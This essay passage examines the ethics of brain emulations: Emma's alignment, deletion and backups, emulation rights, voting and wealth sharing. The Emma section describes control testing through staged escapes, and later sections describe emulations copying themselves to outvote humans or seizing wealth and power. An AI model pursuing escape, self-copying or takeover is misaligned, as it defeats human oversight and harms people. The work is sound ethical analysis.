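An owner may change emulations' desires to make them reliable. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this with the story of Emma, whom a company called OpenMind creates around 2080. OpenMind's engineers average the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, rather than copying one person, and adjust the result until it can think coherently. By then Emma is at least as capable as an adult human, and the science of the day strongly suggests that she is conscious.

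OpenMind then has to make sure she won't turn against humanity, a process AI researchers call alignment. Bradley and Saad list ten ways it would plausibly wrong her. Four of them bear most directly on whether she could ever agree to her position.

Emma lives in a false world. A prisoner may behave well only to get released, so OpenMind has to find out what Emma would do if she thought she was free. Engineers repeatedly let her believe she has escaped and give her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her and try again. They also discover that she does many office jobs best when she believes she has just had a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday.

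Once OpenMind tells her what she is, she says she would prefer to live outside the research centre, but the security systems stop every attempt to get out. Bradley and Saad point out that she has done nothing to deserve prison.

OpenMind also changes Emma's opinions. When she begins to think it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. Its automated methods make her feel stress or fear whenever she has a thought OpenMind doesn't want, until she stops having it. The engineers want her to hold the resulting values deeply and feel that they are her own.

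She works without pay and tells anyone who asks that she is happy to file their taxes. Bradley and Saad argue that this doesn't count as free consent, because the company that benefits from her attitude also produced it.

One of Caplan's readers wondered why firms wouldn't just copy people who enjoy servitude. Another replied that slavery means involuntary servitude, so nobody can enjoy it. That definition doesn't help much in Emma's case. Someone watching her now would see a willing worker, but the mathematical results on wants and mistakes imply that her behaviour alone can't show whether OpenMind corrected her values or replaced them. The history of how she became willing is better evidence, but OpenMind erased her memory of it.

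OpenMind might object that Emma's life is good on balance, or that it could make up for the harm by giving her a lot of pleasure. Bradley and Saad doubt that a company would pay for this, since most shoppers already prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that lived well. They also borrow Schwitzgebel's example of someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague and can't justify it by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise. A happy life for the final Emma also wouldn't compensate the many earlier versions that OpenMind deleted.

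The company might say instead that if it slowed down, a less scrupulous rival would win. This is a serious objection, but it is a stronger argument for rules that bind every company than for excusing what OpenMind does. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay creating such minds until they have solved these problems, but don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

The emulated nurse would have one advantage over Emma, who had no earlier self to agree to anything. Before her scan, the original nurse could have read a contract, agreed to some tests and refused any editing of her values.

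### What a backup changes

Killing the biological nurse would be murder. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) suggests that whether deleting an emulation is also murder depends on whether anyone has another copy. He opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, "except possibly by their owner". If a backup exists, someone can restore the emulation, so he regards deleting it as at worst like property damage, but he thinks deleting the last copy should count as murder.

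Aaronson's rule against deleting the last copy of an emulation has the advantage of not requiring a test for consciousness. Under the rule, the deletion is wrong because it deprives everyone else of something irreplaceable, whatever the emulation felt. The rule might also give biological humans a special status for a practical reason. Aaronson explores the possibility that quantum physics prevents anyone from copying a living brain perfectly, which would make every biological human a last copy. He treats this as an open scientific question and remains sceptical of his own proposal.

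The rule works less well when the backup is out of date. If a company deletes the nurse five minutes after backing her up, she loses five minutes. But if the only backup is from her first morning and she has since lived for 40 years, restoring it doesn't bring back the woman who lived those years. Aaronson's principle covers this case if the wrong grows with what is lost, but then there is no sharp line between property damage and murder, and a judge would have to decide how many lost years make a deletion murder.

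The rule also covers only destruction, so a company could keep a perfect backup of the emulated pharmacist and leave her lonely for decades without breaking it. The exception for owners would matter a great deal in practice. Aaronson presumably means that people may dispose of their own ideas, but a company could claim the same exception if the law let it own the nurse.

Aaronson acknowledges that copying raises puzzles he can't settle. For example, someone might make a backup of themselves before a dangerous climb, return unharmed, and find the backup expensive and inconvenient to store. He asks whether deleting it would be murder, suicide or neither. Hanson's emulations regard the end of a short-lived copy as something they won't remember, so they would probably say neither. Most biological humans would at least hesitate. A shared legal system would have to rule on such cases before the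 two groups understood each other's attitudes to them.

### Rights for someone who is also a file

One argument for giving emulations rights starts from two principles that Shulman and Bostrom recommend in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). If two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. The same holds if they differ only in how they came into existence. A faithful emulation seems an ideal case for both principles. But they apply only to beings with the same experience, so Caplan could accept both and still consider destroying an emulation no worse than shredding paper.

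The question of social position would probably come up for emulated mice before emulated humans. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Anders Sandberg (2014) considers the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposes judging how people treat them by analogy with living animals. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse. The analogy gives emulated animals no more protection than the law gives living ones, which is often very little. The United States' Animal Welfare Act, for instance, excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most.

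Human emulations would need protections that biological workers do not. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the computer could erase or alter an emulation, or copy her without her knowledge. Sandberg therefore suggests that emulations should own the hardware they run on, or at least have legal protection for it, since it is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant machines could help enforce these protections.

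Laws that set ordinary rights would also need rewriting, because they measure time by the clock. Suppose the minimum wage is £12 an hour and an emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed. If the wage applies to her subjective hours, her employer owes her £12,000 for each clock hour. If it applies to clock hours, she gets £12 for what she experiences as six weeks of continuous work. Thirty days' notice under a contract would give her 82 subjective years. A five-year prison sentence would last 5,000 subjective years, so a judge who overlooked the difference could do enormous harm while applying the law correctly.

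A society that gave emulations rights would depend on mutual understanding much more than one that enslaved them. Courts would have to tell whether an emulation wanted to be copied, whether she had agreed to an edit and how badly a long pause had hurt her. Emulated judges would have to understand what biological people meant by the contracts they signed.

Chomanski argues that good intentions wouldn't be enough. He imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to save a frozen embryo, on condition that the child grows up with a device in its body that lets Balthasar change its personality or kill it by pressing a button. The arrangement would be harmless in a world where everyone acted justly and monstrous in a world of sadists. In the real world, how bad it was would depend on what stopped Balthasar from misusing the button. Chomanski thinks people who create emulations are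 in Balthasar's position.

Licences, inspections and punishments are the obvious safeguards, but they rely on inspectors who are ordinary people too. Chomanski cites studies that found no improvement in children's wellbeing from investigations by child protection services. He would prefer emulations to hire competing protection agencies or choose their citizenship. Agencies or states would then compete for emulations' fees or taxes by looking after them well, so the system would not depend on kindness.

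His proposal has two weaknesses. Emulations earning the wages Hanson predicts would have little to spend on protection. They might also be unable to leave a bad employer completely, because the employer could keep a copy of the file. A nurse who left would be free, but a copy with her memories and her wish to leave would still be on the employer's computer. Competition between agencies would help the copy only if the law already banned keeping such copies and someone could find them.

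### Humans as retirees

In Hanson's main scenario, the positions are nearly reversed. Biological humans can no longer earn wages, because emulations do everything more cheaply, but they own most of the land, shares and patents that the new economy starts from. He expects their share of the world's wealth to fall while its total value rises very fast. Suppose the economy doubled every month, but human wealth doubled only every six weeks because people spent some of it. After a year, humans would be about 400 times richer and would own about a tenth of the world's wealth.

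In his Econlib review, Caplan considers it far-fetched that the economy would double monthly, and says he would be amazed if emulations doubled the present growth rate. He also objects to calling rich human owners "marginalized". He argues that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of today's assets, nobody would call them that, even if they never ran a company. In his view, emulations would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders.

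Hanson answered a reader of that review by asking how much control shareholders have over public firms today. The speed of emulations makes that question more worrying. If the nurse's sister checks on her investments once a week, her emulated broker has, by his own experience, managed them for 19 years since she last looked. She could hire another emulation to watch him, but she would then have to trust that one.

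Hanson compares humans with retired people to explain why emulations wouldn't just take humans' money. Part of his explanation is that everyone relies on the same legal and financial systems. If a court could cancel one person's shares because she is old, every other shareholder would have to worry about losing their own.

This works only if the others think they could be next, and governments have often robbed one group without frightening everyone else. Between 1536 and 1540 the English crown closed the country's monasteries and took their land. It sold much of the land to other landowners, who then keenly defended their own titles. Emulations could draw an even clearer line by taking only from people with living bodies, since no emulation has one.

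Retired people today are protected from such a line because workers expect to retire themselves. A 30-year-old nurse who votes to abolish pensions would lose her own pension at 70, but an emulation will never be a biological human again. Hanson replies that emulations would protect humans in order to protect their own retirement. This argument is weaker than the original comparison, because a law could easily protect retired emulations and leave humans out.

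Hanson recommends mixing human and emulated institutions from the start, so that such a law would do more harm to emulations. If the emulated nurse's pension fund holds the same shares as her sister's, nobody can easily wipe out one fund without damaging the other. Biological humans would be much easier to rob if they kept their wealth in separate funds under separate courts. Shared institutions could protect them even from emulations who felt gratitude but no respect for them, or who no longer understood them at all.

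The comparison also leaves out people who have nothing to retire on. A biological nurse with a rented flat and no savings would be unemployed rather than retired. Hanson advises people to own assets other than their ability to earn wages, which is sensible for those who can afford it. Everyone else would depend on charity or state payments, and emulations might have a claim to the same money.

Shulman and Bostrom show how quickly a growing number of emulations could exhaust a universal basic income. Suppose taxes paid for £1,000 a month for each of 8 billion people, and a trillion emulations then became eligible. Everyone would get about £8 a month. An emulation might live on that, but a biological human would starve. Giving the money to whoever would benefit most could be worse for humans, because the sum that kept a human alive for a day might keep an emulation running for a year.

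*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* discusses these numbers in arguing that digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this conflates two ideas, since a group can outweigh humans by its numbers even if no member has a stronger claim than a human. The objection is especially relevant to emulations, because ordinary ones would feel roughly the pleasures and pains that humans feel. Their advantages would come mainly from being cheap, fast and easy to copy.

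### Votes

Whoever won elections would decide how to share out such payments. Suppose a town has 10,000 biological voters and one emulation, who wants to close the town's hospital. If she makes 10,001 copies of herself the night before the vote and each copy can vote, they can outvote the biological residents.

The copies needn't be expensive. If cost stays proportional to speed even for very slow emulations, as Hanson expects, the hardware that runs one emulation at 1,000 times human speed could instead run a million voters at a thousandth of human speed. Each would experience only 86 seconds a day, which is enough time to vote. If every emulation had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win elections, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that the winners could then rewrite the rules on property.

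Hanson says that one vote per emulation "works badly" and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. The attraction is easy to see from the arithmetic. If *n* copies each run at *s* times human speed, then

votes = *n* × *s*

cost = *k* × *n* × *s*

where *k* is the cost of running one emulation at human speed. A pound spent on hardware buys the same number of votes however someone divides it, so making extra copies before an election no longer helps. A million copies at a thousandth of human speed have 1,000 votes, exactly as many as one emulation at 1,000 times human speed.

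There is a moral argument for this too. A four-year government term lasts 4,000 subjective years for a fast emulation, so she has more of her life at stake. Shulman and Bostrom measure the benefits of a longer life in subjective time, and one could extend the idea to voting.

But weighting votes by speed would give more votes to whoever could pay for more hardware. Eight million emulations at 1,000 times human speed would have as many votes as all 8 billion biological humans, while an emulation who retired to a thousandth of human speed would keep a thousandth of a vote. The system would also require what Hanson calls intrusive monitoring. Officials would have to measure everyone's speed all the time, because otherwise an emulation could rent extra hardware just for the day of the measurement. That might mean giving the state access to the machines that emulations think on.

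As another remedy, Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring anyone who copies herself to share her vote with the copies. They argue that if humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most countries would limit births or require parents to put down a deposit. Rules like these wouldn't single out emulations unfairly, because humans would accept them for themselves.

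Making copies share one vote would stop the hospital plot, but it could disenfranchise nearly all emulations. A trillion copies of 1,000 people would have 1,000 votes in total, against 8 billion for biological humans. The rule would also treat copies who separated centuries ago as one person with conflicting views. A compromise might give copies a growing share of a vote as their lives diverged, though officials would then have to decide how different two copies had become.

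None of these systems gives political equality to both individuals and groups. A constitution could give each group its own legislative chamber and let either chamber block changes to the other group's basic rights. This would protect biological humans as long as emulations respected the constitution. It would work best if the two groups understood each other well enough to tell a threat from an ordinary disagreement about taxes.

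### Speed as class

Hanson expects faster emulations to have higher status. Managers would run faster than their staff to coordinate more tasks, and faster emulations would tend to live in city centres. He also expects speeds to cluster, with each cluster about eight times as fast as the one below. The clusters might run at 1, 8, 64, 512 and 4,096 times human speed.

People would constantly notice differences in speed. If someone running at 64 times human speed pauses for a minute to think, a colleague running at 512 times experiences an eight-minute wait. The colleague can slow down for the meeting, but she then misses what her friends are doing. Over time, people would probably work with, marry and share jokes with others at their own speed, and the jokes would be old by the time slower people heard them.

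Speed would differ from social class today because an emulation could rent more speed for an afternoon. Hanson thinks emulations would therefore show off by talking cleverly more than by talking fast. The speed an emulation could afford all year might be a better sign of status. In his scenario, wages would be fairly equal, but speeds and lifespans would vary much more.

Biological humans could never move up to a faster class. Even the richest person on Earth would talk at the speed of the lowest class in this example, although she could pay a fast emulation to talk for her. Hanson also thinks that strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations, partly because a ruler could run faster than everyone she ruled. During one minute of criticism from a biological politician, a ruler running at 1,000 times human speed would have about 17 hours to prepare an answer.

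### A bargain that both sides could keep

At first, humans would own the computers and write the laws, while emulations could do little except plead or refuse to work. Sympathy would matter most during this period, because humans would have the power to grant emulations rights but the least need to do so. Later, if Hanson is right about growth, emulations would do nearly all the work and could probably take whatever they wanted. Humans would then need protection that didn't depend on their being useful.

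Both sides could gain by agreeing on terms early. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. Someone who wants to maximize total wellbeing would find the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it over 90% as good as having everything themselves, because the economy would be so much larger.

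How good that bargain is for humans depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. If the economy doubled every month, a 0.01% share would be worth more than today's entire economy after a little over 13 months. At 3% growth a year, that would take about 310 years. Anyone who shares Caplan's doubts about growth should want humans to insist on a much larger share.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider dividing resources according to bargaining power. They think this comes "perilously close" to the view that might makes right, and it gives no guidance to someone who wants to help the weak. Such a division between humans and emulations would also be unstable, because the side that is stronger at first may be weaker a year later. If humans used their early advantage to enslave emulations, they would set an example that emulations could follow once they became stronger.

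The hardest part is getting the stronger side to keep the agreement. Law can help while each side needs the other's courts and banks, but a group that can rewrite the law will keep it only if it wants to. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who support the arrangement and pass that support on to later minds. They recognize an ethical problem with this, since someone would be designing people to agree. Parents try to teach their children to respect existing rules, but many people would object if parents engineered that respect into their children's genes.

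Emulations could reduce the problem, because nobody has to edit a mind that already has the right character. If the biological nurse has kept her promises for 50 years, people could choose her for that reason and copy her unchanged. This would spare her what OpenMind did to Emma. But Caplan's slave owners would use the same method to find workers who never complained, so it would matter a lot who did the choosing and whether the nurse could see the terms and refuse before being scanned.
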